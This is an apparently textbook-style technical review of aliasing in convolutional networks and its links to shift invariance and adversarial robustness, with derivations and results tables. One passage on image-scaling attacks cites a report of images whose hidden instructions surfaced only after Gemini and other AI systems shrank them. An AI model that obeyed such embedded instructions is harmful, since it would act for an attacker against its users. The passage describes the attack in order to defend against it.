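APS is exact only for whole-pixel shifts, which a moving camera rarely produces. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) aimed to make a network invariant to fractional shifts too. They define a half-pixel shift by taking the one smooth curve that passes through all the samples and has no frequency above the Nyquist frequency, then sampling it halfway between the original samples. A network can be invariant to such shifts only if its feature maps always represent the underlying curve accurately, which aliasing prevents.

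For the downsampling layers, Michaeli and colleagues set every frequency at or above the new Nyquist frequency to zero in the Fourier transform, much as FrequencyLowCut pooling does. That still leaves the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between convolutions. Squaring a wave of frequency f, for example, doubles its frequency:

cos²(2πfn) = ½ + ½ cos(2π · 2f · n).

If f is 0.375 cycles per sample, squaring the wave produces a new wave with a frequency of 0.75, which the grid cannot distinguish from 0.25. Enlarging the map before squaring it prevents this error. On a grid twice as dense, the original wave has a frequency of 0.1875 and its square contains a wave with a frequency of 0.375, which the denser grid can represent. A low-pass filter then removes this wave, because the original grid cannot represent it, and only the correct constant ½ remains after downsampling.

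The same procedure works for any polynomial. A polynomial of degree d widens the range of frequencies by a factor of d, and a grid (d + 1)/2 times as dense is enough. Some frequencies may still fold on that grid, but they land outside the original range, where the filter removes them. The procedure is not exact for the ReLU, because its sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies. Michaeli and colleagues therefore used the polynomial a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients that each channel learns during training.

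They built these layers into ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, and trained it on ImageNet. All versions used circular padding, which treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts (%) | Consistency, half-pixel shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12 | 94.82 | 92.03 |
| With APS | 82.11 | 100.00 | 93.23 |
| Filtered downsampling, modified normalization, plain polynomial | 80.66 | 97.03 | 96.99 |
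| The same, with the polynomial applied on a denser grid | 81.04 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The third row supports Azulay and Weiss's argument about nonlinear steps. With nearly ideal filters at every downsampling layer, about 3% of predictions still changed after a shift, and treating the activations as well eliminated these remaining changes. APS gained little on half-pixel shifts because it leaves the aliasing in place. The normalization layers caused most of the alias-free network's loss in accuracy, because they had to scale a whole map by one number instead of each position separately.

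### An adversary that only moves the image

Michaeli and colleagues then let an adversary choose the shift. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every position on a grid. The whole-pixel grid had 961 positions and the half-pixel grid had 3,969. The ordinary ConvNeXt fell from 82.12% accuracy to 76.63% on the whole-pixel grid and 73.65% on the half-pixel grid. APS kept its accuracy on whole pixels but fell to 79.68% on half pixels. On a third grid with finer fractions, it scored 76.31%, below the ordinary network's 77.82%. The alias-free network stayed at 81.04% on all three grids. Its invariance to these shifts is mathematically guaranteed, so a better search for shifts would not help the adversary.

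The guarantee covers circular shifts with ideal interpolation. Under more realistic shifts, the alias-free network kept a smaller advantage. When the adversary moved the cropped area by up to ten pixels, it was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 2 points more accurate than APS. Shifman and Weiss found that the alias-free network kept its predicted class under the worst realistic one-pixel shift for 97.3% of images, compared with 86.5% for ResNet50. Under the worst shift of up to nine pixels, it did so for 87.7%, compared with 69.8% for ResNet50.

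Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 transformer follows the same pattern. Under the worst half-pixel shift, the larger model was 81.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for a version with APS and 71.3% for the ordinary model. Training the larger model took 487 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 98 and 69 hours for the other two, mainly because of the repeated Fourier transforms.

Adversaries that shift an image have little in common with FGSM or PGD, which perturb its pixels. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel can change a pixel by 255 levels, far beyond the usual budget of eight, but the adversary has only a few thousand shifts to choose from and can try them all. FGSM and PGD can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image independently, but only within the budget. Most shifts exceed that budget, and few of the perturbations within it are shifts, so resistance to one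 attack does not imply resistance to the other.

Exact shift invariance can make a pixel attack more durable. It applies to every image, including one that an attacker has perturbed, so if a perturbation fools the alias-free network, every circular shift of the perturbed image fools it too. Both alias-free papers test adversarially chosen shifts, so their results don't show whether removing the aliasing made the networks harder to fool with pixel perturbations.

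### How invariance can shrink the margin

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) argues that invariance can make pixel attacks easier. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of an image's d pixels by a weight, adds the results and compares the total, w·x, with a threshold. If the weights are scaled so that Σwᵢ² = 1, the margin is the gap between the highest total in one class and the lowest total in the other. With the threshold in the middle of this gap, an L2 attacker needs a perturbation of at least half the margin to change any training image's class.

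Now suppose that every circular shift of a training image must belong to the same class as the original. Over all d shifts of an image x, each weight meets each pixel exactly once, so the average total is

(Σwᵢ)(Σxᵢ)/d.

This average depends on the image only through the sum of its pixels. Let a be an image from the class with the lower totals and b one from the other class. Among the shifts of a, the highest total is at least the average, and among the shifts of b, the lowest total is at most the average. The margin therefore cannot exceed

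(Σwᵢ)(Σbᵢ − Σaᵢ)/d.

For weights of unit length, Σwᵢ is at most √d, and it reaches √d only if every weight equals 1/√d. With equal weights, an image's weighted pixel sum is the same for every shift, so the bound is exact. The largest margin between the two images and all their shifts is therefore √d times the difference in their mean brightness, regardless of shape or texture. If the two classes overlap in mean brightness, no linear classifier can separate all the shifts.

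(Unequal weights can still separate some training sets, with a smaller margin. But a linear score that is invariant for every possible image must weight all pixels equally.)

Singla and colleagues illustrate this with two images, one with a single white dot on grey and one with a single black dot on grey. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images are a distance of 2 apart. The best boundary would normally lie halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. If the classifier must be shift invariant, however, only the sum of each image's pixels matters, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black dot. Each image is then only 1/√d from the boundary, where d is the number of pixels. For a 32 by 32 image, that distance is 1/32.

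The attack that crosses this distance darkens every pixel of the white-dot image by 1/1,024, which brings the mean to zero. That is about an eighth of one level on the usual 256-level scale. Because the change is uniform, it has the lowest possible frequency, so no anti-aliasing filter would weaken it, and the attack succeeds without any aliasing.

Singla and colleagues prove a similar result in a narrower setting, two-layer neural networks of infinite width trained on one image and its exact negative. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, places the decision boundary halfway between the images. A convolutional network that averages its feature map at the end instead classifies by the sign of the mean brightness. Networks of finite width behaved as predicted on the dot images. Changing the fully connected network's decision took a perturbation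 of length close to 1, while changing the convolutional network's took only about 1/√d.

### Evidence from trained networks

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones that were exactly invariant to circular shifts. Both kinds had similar accuracy on clean images, but the fully connected networks were more robust to a ten-step PGD attack, especially when larger perturbations were allowed.

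In another, better-controlled MNIST experiment, the more shift-invariant networks were less adversarially robust. Each network had one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters as large as the image, and only the amount of circular padding varied. With no padding, each filter fits in a single position, so the network is fully connected, and its consistency was 18%. With 28 pixels of padding, the filters slide over the whole image, and consistency reached 98%.

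Results for larger networks are harder to interpret because the networks also differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet (an early convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers) had a shift consistency of 35% and a fully connected network 29%, compared with more than 75% for every ResNet. The two less consistent networks had lower clean accuracy but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet was again the least consistent and most robust of the convolutional networks. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 78% and 84%, were more robust than two ResNets with 87% and 88%.

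If aliasing were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability and shift sensitivity measured it well, these rankings should have been reversed. But the networks also differ in depth and architecture. Singla and colleagues could rule out batch normalization as the explanation because AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without it. They also used a fairly weak attack, ten-step PGD without AutoAttack.

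### How far the argument reaches anti-aliased networks

In the linear case, we can calculate how much robustness is lost by extending a strided network's partial invariance to all shifts. Take a 224 by 224 image with a single dot and a total stride of 32. Shifts by multiples of the stride can move the dot to 7 × 7 = 49 positions. A linear classifier can put all its weight on those positions, 1/7 on each, which leaves the white-dot and black-dot images at a distance of 1/7 from the boundary. With invariance to all shifts, the weight must spread over all 50,176 pixels, and the distance falls to 1/224. By this calculation, perfect anti-aliasing would let an attack succeed with a perturbation 32 times smaller.

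Real networks are not linear, though, and this made a large difference in another of Singla and colleagues' experiments. They made one class from waves that complete an odd number of cycles across a row of 2,000 samples and the other from waves that complete an even number. Every wave has a mean of zero, so no linear classifier could separate the two classes and all their shifts. Yet the shift-invariant convolutional network learned the task and was harder to attack than the fully connected one. With 50 waves in each class, the average adversarial perturbation had a length of 0.272 for the convolutional network and 0.129 for the fully connected one. When the classes consisted of random, mutually perpendicular vectors instead, the convolutional network was easier to attack, with an average length of 0.033 compared with 0.113 for the fully connected network.

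A nonlinear network can use shift-invariant quantities other than mean brightness. For example, a circular shift changes the phase of each Fourier entry X[k] but not its strength |X[k]|, and the strengths distinguish odd waves from even ones perfectly. Singla and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much variety the shifts add. All shifts of a wave are mixtures of one sine and one cosine, whereas the shifts of a random vector spread in all 2,000 directions and leave less distance between the classes. Whether invariance harms robustness therefore depends on the data, and photographs fit neither extreme.

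Most anti-aliased networks are also far from exactly shift-invariant. Blur pooling raised shift consistency far less than the padding did in the MNIST experiment, so the margin argument gives little reason to expect blur pooling to noticeably weaken a network. The argument applies more directly to Michaeli and colleagues' alias-free network, which is exactly invariant to circular shifts, but even there it shows only that robustness could fall, not by how much.

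Saha and Gokhale compared pooling layers within the same architecture, which avoids many confounding differences. They found that TIPS made convolutional networks more robust than earlier pooling methods did to adversarial perturbations at several budgets. This conflicts with a general rule that greater invariance makes a network less robust. Invariance to circular shifts also can't explain the advantage over APS and LPS, since those methods are just as invariant to those shifts.

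Less aliasing might explain part of TIPS's gain in robustness. TIPS blends neighbouring samples using positive weights that add up to one. This blurs the signal slightly, so TIPS aliases less than APS, which does not blur. But for horizontal or vertical stripes, TIPS aliases at least as much as averaging each two-by-two block, which aliases more than Zhang's longer filters. TIPS networks also had higher clean accuracy and were trained with two extra loss terms, one of which trains the layer to undo random shifts. Any of these differences could also have contributed to the gain.

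## How much aliasing standard and adversarially trained networks contain

A network that learned to smooth its feature maps before downsampling would alias very little, even with a stride of 2. In 2021 and 2022, two groups measured the aliasing in trained networks and disagreed about its role in adversarial attacks.

### Where a network could learn to filter

Vasconcelos and colleagues placed blur filters only where a network cannot learn its own. They found these places by tracing what they call the critical path, which runs from the last nonlinear function or skip connection to the subsampling step and often contains only one or two convolutions. Earlier layers could also reduce aliasing by smoothing their feature maps very strongly, but the architecture does not require them to.

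Training on more varied images might lead a network to learn filtering. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by training ResNet50 on randomly distorted images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 77.32%, compared with 77.36% without the distortions, 77.76% with fixed blur filters instead, and 78.45% with both. In their test with missing frequency bands, the network trained on distorted images was more accurate than the ordinary one only if the missing band was among the lowest. They conclude that varied training data cannot replace the filters. This evidence is indirect because they compared accuracy, not the amount of aliasing.

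### Telling 400 waves apart

Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, began with a task that aliasing ought to make impossible. Each input is a 32 by 32 image of a wave pattern with some noise,

x[i, j] = cos(ω₁i + θ₁) · cos(ω₂j + θ₂) + A · noise,

and the network has to name the pair of frequencies (ω₁, ω₂). There are 20 possible frequencies in each direction, evenly spaced from zero to just below half a cycle per pixel, which makes 400 classes. The phases θ₁ and θ₂ are random, so the network cannot memorize particular images.

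The networks were small ResNets with two downsampling steps, and a 20-layer one reached 99.2% accuracy. If the two steps had simply kept every fourth pixel in each direction, the 20 frequencies would have folded onto six distinguishable ones, leaving 36 distinguishable pairs out of 400. No classifier working from the remaining pixels could then have got more than 9% right. The ResNets also did better than fully connected networks, which do not downsample. With more noise, adding channels helped, but adding layers did not and sometimes hurt.

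Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the channels make up for each other's losses. For example, suppose one channel adds each sample to its left-hand neighbour and another subtracts the neighbour from it, both with a stride of 2. Waves of 1/6 and 1/3 of a cycle per pixel have the same frequency after downsampling. But the adding channel multiplies the slower wave's amplitude by 1.73 and leaves the faster wave's unchanged, while the subtracting channel does the reverse, so a later layer can tell the waves apart by comparing the two channels.

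Together, these two channels lose no information. The stride groups the samples into pairs, and the sum and difference of each pair determine both samples. The output always has exactly twice the energy of the input, since (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) for any pair a, b.

The amount of aliasing measured can depend on whether channels are examined together or separately. The method of Haider and colleagues computes aliasing from the weights of a whole layer, summing over all its channels. For the two channels here, the aliasing terms cancel exactly, and the bounds on the output's energy coincide. A measure that examines one channel at a time would detect aliasing in both. Both studies that measured aliasing in trained image networks used measures of this second kind.

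### Sorting the frequencies in a ResNet

Ribeiro and Schön then turned to ResNet34, a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet. At each downsampling step they took the Fourier transform of every map before and after samples were discarded. By the folding formula, four frequencies of the large map contribute to each frequency of the small one, and only one of the four belongs there. They counted a contribution as significant if it exceeded a tenth of the largest value in the small map's spectrum. Every frequency of the small map then fell into one of four categories:

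- no pass, if none of the four contributions is significant;
- non-aliased, if only the correct one is;
- aliased, if a single false one is;
- aliased-tangled, if several are, so that later layers would have to separate a mixture.

For one test photograph, Ribeiro and Schön found almost no aliasing after the first convolution: 65% of the frequencies were negligible, 33% were non-aliased, and the two aliased categories had 1% each. After a later strided convolution, 15% were negligible, 10% were non-aliased, and the aliased categories had 35% and 39%. The low aliasing after the first convolution fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that the large filters in a ResNet's first convolution can learn to blur, though photographs also contain little fine detail.

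On average across the test images, channels and downsampling steps, about half of the frequencies were aliased, and most of those were tangled. The aliased share was highest in the last layers. In the network that classified wave patterns with 99.2% accuracy, more than half of the frequencies were aliased. These networks therefore performed well without having learned to prevent aliasing.

Two further comparisons count against a strong link between aliasing and errors. The aliased share was almost identical for photographs ResNet34 classified correctly and those it got wrong. When Ribeiro and Schön attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD under an L∞ budget, the aliased share rose only slightly as the budget grew. They concluded that aliasing did not appear to be the main weakness the attack exploits.

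The aliased share does not fully support that conclusion. It is the fraction of frequencies that receive a significant false contribution, and it does not measure how large the contribution is or whether it affects the prediction. Since half of the frequencies are already aliased, an attack could change the strength of those contributions without changing the share. The result does make it unlikely that attacks work by creating aliasing where there was none.

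### Deriving the aliasing measure

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, measure aliasing by downsampling each feature map twice, once in the usual way and once without aliasing, and taking the distance between the two results.

Take one channel of a strided convolution. Running the convolution with a stride of 1 gives a dense map z of 2N by 2N samples. Running it with a stride of 2 gives the map that the network actually uses, y[m, n] = z[2m, 2n], with N by N samples. Grabinski and colleagues take the Fourier transform of each map and divide by its number of samples:

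Z[k, l] = (1/4N²) Σ z[m, n] · e^(−2πi(km + ln)/2N),

Y[k, l] = (1/N²) Σ y[m, n] · e^(−2πi(km + ln)/N).

With this scaling, the factor of ¼ in the two-dimensional folding formula disappears:

Y[k, l] = Z[k, l] + Z[k + N, l] + Z[k, l + N] + Z[k + N, l + N].

The alias-free version sets Z to zero wherever the frequency in either direction is at or above the new Nyquist frequency. The remaining low frequencies are in the four corners of Z, because the highest indices represent negative frequencies close to zero. Joining these corners gives an N by N spectrum, Y_free.

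Each entry of Y_free contains just one of the four terms in the sum for Y[k, l], the one whose frequency is low in both directions. (At the new Nyquist frequency itself it contains none.) Subtracting Y_free from Y therefore removes the correct term and leaves the three folded ones. The aliasing measure adds up the absolute values of these differences and averages the totals over the K channels:

AM = (1/K) Σ over channels of Σ |Y[k, l] − Y_free[k, l]|.

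The measure is therefore the total size of the folded terms. For the grey row with its alternating pattern of ±8/255, the average is 0.5314 in the network's version and 0.5 in the alias-free version. All other entries are equal, so the one-dimensional measure is 0.0314, or 8/255, the amplitude of the folded wave.

A map with no frequencies at or above the new Nyquist frequency has a measure of zero. In two dimensions, a map that does contain such frequencies can also have a measure of zero, because the measure adds the three folded terms before taking the absolute value, and these terms can cancel.

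### What else changes the measure

The aliasing measure is an absolute distance, so it grows with the size of the features. Doubling a convolution's weights doubles its outputs and its aliasing measure, but if a normalization layer then rescales each channel to a standard size, the network's predictions stay the same. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different measures. Dividing by the total size of the spectrum would remove this problem, but Grabinski and colleagues do not do this.

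The measure also depends on the size of the map. For random noise of fixed strength, its expected value is proportional to N, so halving the width and height of a map halves it. For a single wave, the size of the map makes no difference. Real feature maps lie between these cases. In a 2025 thesis that repeats and extends the 2022 experiments, Grabinski reports much higher values in the second layer of a network than in the third and attributes the difference to map size. Ribeiro and Schön found a larger share of aliased frequencies in later layers. They tested a different network on different images, but even within one network, an absolute distance and a share could rank the layers in opposite orders.

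Textured input images also produce higher values than smooth ones. The edges of the map affect the result too, because the Fourier transform treats opposite edges as neighbours, so a difference between them counts as fine detail. For example, a row that rises evenly from 0 to 7 averages 3.5, but its even samples (0, 2, 4 and 6) average 3, and the measure counts the gap of 0.5 as aliasing even though the row is smooth. Grabinski lists a related effect among the limitations, along with the ripples that a sharp frequency cutoff adds to the alias-free map.

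Most of these influences are the same for two networks that share an architecture and process the same images, which is the comparison Grabinski and colleagues mainly made with the measure. The size of the features can still differ because it depends on training.

### Robust and standard networks compared

Grabinski and colleagues collected adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench in two residual architectures, PreAct ResNet-18 and the much wider WideResNet-28-10. They compared each group with normally trained networks of the same architecture, one for PreAct ResNet-18 and two for WideResNet-28-10. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the differences.

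The wide network downsamples in its second and third layers, on both the main path and the skip connection. The adversarially trained networks aliased less than the standard ones at all four points. The table gives the correlation between the aliasing measure and robust accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect negative linear relationship.

| Downsampling step in WideResNet-28-10 | Correlation |
|---|---|
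| Second layer, main path | −0.87 |
| Second layer, skip connection | −0.97 |
| Third layer, main path | −0.77 |
| Third layer, skip connection | −0.91 |

PreAct ResNet-18 also downsamples in a fourth layer. Most of its adversarially trained versions aliased much less than the standard version in the second and third layers, but there was no significant difference in the fourth. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that deep layers, which encode the content of an image in a few active units, are harder to disturb through aliasing. A network can withstand AutoAttack fairly well even if its last downsampling step aliases about as much as a standard network's.

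The robust networks' aliasing was low only in relative terms and still well above zero. Yet Grabinski and colleagues write that any value above zero should, in theory, make a network easy to attack. If so, the theory gives little indication of how easy the attack would be.

They interpret the difference as a sign that robust networks have learned to downsample more accurately. The skip connections suggest a somewhat different reading. Their one-by-one convolutions cannot blur any single incoming map, though they could produce smoother maps by mixing channels so that fine detail cancels. Otherwise, lower aliasing in the skip connections must come from smoother incoming maps or smaller values, which would mean that the network computes different features while the downsampling step itself is unchanged.

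### Two clusters and one line

The strong correlations come largely from the gap between two groups of networks. Both standard wide networks have a robust accuracy of 0%, and the adversarially trained ones score much higher. Any property that differs between the groups will correlate strongly with robust accuracy across all the networks, even if it has no relation to robustness within either group.

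Grabinski and colleagues report accuracy under PGD and aliasing in the second layer for a separate set of seven PreAct ResNet-18 networks. Across all seven, the correlation between the two measures is −0.90, but this depends on two networks that had little or no robustness, one because it had ordinary training and the other because it lost its robustness during fast adversarial training. Among the remaining five, the correlation is +0.19. The network with the least aliasing, at 3.99, had a robust accuracy of 46.7%, while the one with the most, at 6.30, had the highest robust accuracy, 56.4%. Five networks are too few to rule out a relationship, but they give no support to the idea that less aliasing makes an already robust network more robust.

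The standard wide network from RobustBench aliased less than the one that Grabinski and colleagues trained, but neither had any robust accuracy. Ordinary differences in training can therefore change measured aliasing without making a network robust.

### Less aliasing as a by-product

Adversarial training could reduce aliasing even if aliasing were harmless. One unit might compute the sum of two neighbouring pixels while another computes their difference. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, such as 0.52 and 0.48, which give a sum of 1.00 and a difference of 0.04. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can change either result by up to 0.063, which is about 6% of the sum but enough to reverse the sign of the difference.

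Training on attacked images thus pushes the network toward relying on sums and ignoring small differences, even at a stride of 1, where no aliasing occurs. The resulting maps are smoother, so they contain less detail to alias at the next downsampling step, and measured aliasing falls. It would probably fall most in early layers, which are closest to the pixels, consistent with the results for PreAct ResNet-18.

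Grabinski reports that AutoAttack's perturbations lie mainly in low frequencies against robust networks, while those against standard networks can lie in low, middle or high frequencies. Grabinski and colleagues take such differences as a hint that attacks on standard networks exploit aliasing. But an attacker would also avoid high frequencies if a robust network did not respond to them, whether or not it downsampled.

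Aliasing may still play a causal role. Smoother feature maps might improve robustness partly because less fine detail is aliased during downsampling, but comparing pretrained networks cannot separate this benefit from the benefit of ignoring fragile detail.

### Handwritten digits with three kinds of pooling

The 2025 thesis adds a small experiment that varies the downsampling method but keeps the rest of the architecture fixed. Grabinski trained convolutional networks on the MNIST digits with strided convolution, max pooling or average pooling, using either ordinary training or FGSM adversarial training. Each combination had three runs. The L∞ budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, much larger than the usual budget for photographs. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

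| Downsampling | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Aliasing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | Ordinary | 99.30 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 8.91 ± 2.17 |
| Max pooling | Ordinary | 99.44 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 29.07 ± 2.10 |
| Average pooling | Ordinary | 99.21 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 18.50 ± 0.95 |
| Strided convolution | FGSM | 98.78 ± 0.33 | 54.97 ± 38.98 | 9.15 ± 5.42 |
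| Max pooling | FGSM | 98.20 ± 0.03 | 25.05 ± 10.21 | 11.49 ± 0.98 |
| Average pooling | FGSM | 98.68 ± 0.21 | 55.86 ± 35.55 | 16.75 ± 2.11 |

After ordinary training, the aliasing measure varied by a factor of three between the methods, but every network had a robust accuracy of 0%. Relatively low aliasing was not enough to protect a network from this attack, although the attack's budget is so large that it would hide any modest advantage.

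Strided convolution is the most informative case because its robustness improved without a drop in average measured aliasing. Its average robust accuracy rose from 0% to 55% with adversarial training, while its aliasing measure stayed about the same, at 8.91 before and 9.15 after. Max pooling fits the hypothesis better. It aliased most after ordinary training, and adversarial training cut its aliasing by more than half. But it still had the lowest robust accuracy after adversarial training, even though its aliasing measure was then lower than that of average pooling.

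Among the FGSM-trained networks, average pooling had both the most aliasing and the highest average robust accuracy. This contradicts the idea that less aliasing always means more robustness, but it isn't evidence that more aliasing helps. The lead over strided convolution is 0.9 percentage points, with standard deviations of 36 and 39 points. Grabinski suspects that some of the runs suffered catastrophic overfitting. With three runs each, one such failure can change the ranking, so even the gap between average and max pooling could be due to chance.

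### A network with nothing to downsample

Grabinski also trained a fully connected network with three layers and about 40,000 parameters on the same digits. It has no feature maps and no stride, so the spatial aliasing described by the folding formula cannot occur. After ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 97.68% and its robust accuracy was 0%, the same robust accuracy as the convolutional networks. Like Goodfellow and colleagues' softmax classifier, it was vulnerable without aliasing.

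The result does not show how much aliasing contributes to vulnerability in networks that do downsample. Smaller attack budgets allow a more useful comparison than budgets at which both kinds of network fail completely. The convolutional network was more robust up to a budget of about 0.07. Beyond that the fully connected network did better, and by 0.1 attacks had effectively defeated both. If aliasing made the convolutional network weaker at small budgets, other features of its design more than made up for it.

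The perturbations against the convolutional network were finely structured and spread over the whole image, while those against the fully connected network were blocky and concentrated on the digit. An attack through aliasing would need fine structure. But small convolutional filters also respond to fine local patterns at a stride of 1, even without downsampling, so convolution alone could explain the difference.

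## An attack built from aliasing and a network redesigned to resist it

The studies that measured aliasing could not show whether it helps attacks. In 2022, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested this more directly by building an attack that works only through aliasing. They then redesigned two standard networks to alias less and tested how well these withstood FGSM and PGD.

### A picture hidden in a checkerboard

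Their toy system consists of one filter, which subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it, and a stride of 2 in both directions. Its output is a half-size map of the image's vertical edges. The attacker chooses any target picture T, multiplies it by a checkerboard of +1 and −1 and by the budget ε = 16/255, and adds the result to the image x:

x′[m, n] = x[m, n] + ε · (−1)^(m+n) · T[m, n].

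At full size, the addition is too fine and faint for a person to notice. The filter turns it into

ε · (−1)^(m+n) · (T[m, n] + T[m, n−1]),

because the subtraction cancels the change of sign between neighbours. The stride keeps only even rows and columns, where (−1)^(m+n) always equals 1. Neighbouring values of a picture are usually similar, so the output gains roughly 2εT, a half-size copy of the target picture with a strength of up to 32/255, or 0.125. In smooth areas, where neighbouring pixels differ by only a few hundredths, this swamps the real signal.

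The checkerboard shifts the coarse structure of T to the highest frequencies, and the stride folds it back to its original low frequencies. A low-pass filter before the stride would remove the shifted structure.

This system is unusually vulnerable to the attack because its edge filter doubles the amplitude of the finest patterns and blocks uniform ones. Without aliasing, an attacker who wanted a constant false edge signal would have to add brightness that rises steadily across the image. Over 224 pixels, a rise from −ε to +ε changes the output by only 2ε/223, compared with 2ε for the checkerboard. A trained network has many filters, some of which respond to coarse patterns, so attacks on it depend less on aliasing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba conclude only that ordinary attacks may plausibly exploit aliasing too.

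### Attacks on image resizing

A similar attack works before an image reaches a network. Many systems first shrink each picture to a fixed size, and Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can alter a large image so that it turns into a different picture when shrunk. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, described this as targeted aliasing and traced it to resizing methods that use only a few of the pixels. For example, a method that copies every fourth pixel in each direction ignores 15 of every 16. When the resizing method instead filtered the image by averaging all the pixels, even attackers who knew about this defence could succeed only by visibly overwriting the original image. Quiring and colleagues attribute this success, which is rare among defences in machine learning, to resizing having a simpler structure than a deep network.

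Deployed products still have this weakness. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images whose hidden instructions became readable only after Google's Gemini and other AI systems had shrunk them. The security company recommends either not resizing images or showing users the shrunken version. Filtering does not fix the network's own weaknesses, since a correctly resized image can still carry an ordinary adversarial perturbation. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) found that an attack on the resizing step and the classifier together could exploit weaknesses in four of five defences for that step.

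### What filtering costs an attacker

When a stride of 2 acts directly on an image, an attacker can raise every kept pixel by c using a perturbation with half the Euclidean norm of one that brightens the whole image by c. An ideal low-pass filter applied before the stride removes this advantage.

The filter passes only the coarse part of the perturbation. For every kept pixel to rise by c, this part must brighten the whole image uniformly by c. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so adding any fine pattern would only increase the perturbation's L2 norm. The uniform brightening alone therefore has the smallest L2 norm, and the filter doubles the L2 budget the attacker needs. For c = 8/255 on one channel of a 32 by 32 image, that budget rises from about 0.5 to 1.0. The L∞ budget remains c.

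The factor of two holds for any pattern that the small map can represent, not just a uniform one, but the result applies to a single layer. In a trained network, the weights before the stride and the nonlinear steps after it also affect how large a perturbation the attack needs, and several filtered strides in a row could multiply that size.

Under an L∞ budget, an ideal filter can help the attacker. A blur whose weights are non-negative and add up to one returns an average, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither does the output. An ideal filter's weights follow the sinc function, so some are negative. For a stride of 2, they are 0.5 at the centre, 0.318 one pixel away, zero at two pixels and −0.106 at three. An attacker who raises the pixels under positive weights and lowers those under negative ones changes the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The seven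 central weights alone give 1.35ε. If the filter removes high frequencies from the Fourier transform of a 32-sample row, the change is 2.08ε, and filtering in both directions raises it to 4.3ε. The attacker can achieve this maximum at chosen positions but not across the whole map at once.

### Blurring and computing on a denser grid

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba changed three kinds of layer. For a layer with a stride of S, they followed the steps of blur pooling but set the blur's cutoff at the new Nyquist frequency, 1/(2S) cycles per sample.

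For max pooling with K by K windows, they add a second blur before taking the maximum. They reason that max pooling samples the map irregularly, keeping one value per window, so the map should contain no frequencies above 1/(2K) cycles per sample. They call this argument heuristic because no simple polynomial approximates the maximum well enough for an exact one.

The change to the ReLU does rest on a polynomial. On inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, a polynomial of degree four approximates the ReLU with a mean squared error below 1%:

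ReLU(t) ≈ t/2 − (t⁴ − 18t² − 9)/(24√(2π)).

Such a polynomial can widen a map's range of frequencies fourfold. To make room for this, the redesigned layer computes the ReLU on a grid twice as dense in each direction. The theory also calls for blurring the map beforehand to halve its range of frequencies, which provides the other factor of two. After the ReLU, the layer returns the map to its original size.

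Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba prove that the remaining aliasing error is at most twice the polynomial's approximation error. Both errors are averages over the map, but an attacker looks for exceptions to the average. At t = 4, which is rare in normally distributed data, the polynomial gives 2.7 instead of 4. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba acknowledge that a small absolute error can still be large relative to a weak coarse signal.

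The filters are also far from ideal. To limit distortions at the edges, they shrink from seven weights on maps at least 24 samples high to three on maps less than 16 samples high. Some aliasing therefore remains, especially deep in the network.

### The quantile-shifted ReLU

Because blurring alone seemed insufficient against an attacker, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also moved the ReLU's threshold. Let Z be one channel's feature map and Z_q its q-quantile, the value below which a fraction q of the map lies. The quantile-shifted ReLU is

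QReLU_q(Z) = max(Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0).

They set q to 0.4. If the quantile is negative, the layer raises the whole map until the quantile reaches zero and then applies the ReLU, so about 60% of the values stay nonzero. If the quantile is positive, the layer acts as an ordinary ReLU.

For example, suppose a channel contains the values −5, −4, −2, −1, 1 and 3. An ordinary ReLU outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3. The 0.4-quantile is −2, so the shifted version adds 2 to every value and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5.

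The justification again treats the layer as irregular sampling. An ordinary ReLU discards the negative values, and if few values remain, the aliasing error can be large compared with them. Keeping at least 60% of the values limits this. The argument is partly convincing, because a layer that clips fewer values creates less new detail. At q = 0, the layer clips nothing and creates no new frequencies, but it is then linear apart from the shift, and a network needs nonlinear steps to learn complex tasks. At q = 0.4, the function still has the sharp corner that creates arbitrarily fine detail.

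The shift also has an effect unrelated to aliasing. If an attacker lowers every value in the example by 1, the ordinary ReLU's output changes to 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2. The quantile also falls by 1, to −3, so the shifted ReLU adds 3 instead of 2 and its output stays at 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5. The layer cancels the attacker's change completely. An anti-aliasing filter would not remove this change, because a uniform change has the lowest possible frequency. In this way, the layer works as a form of normalization, adjusting each channel separately for every image.

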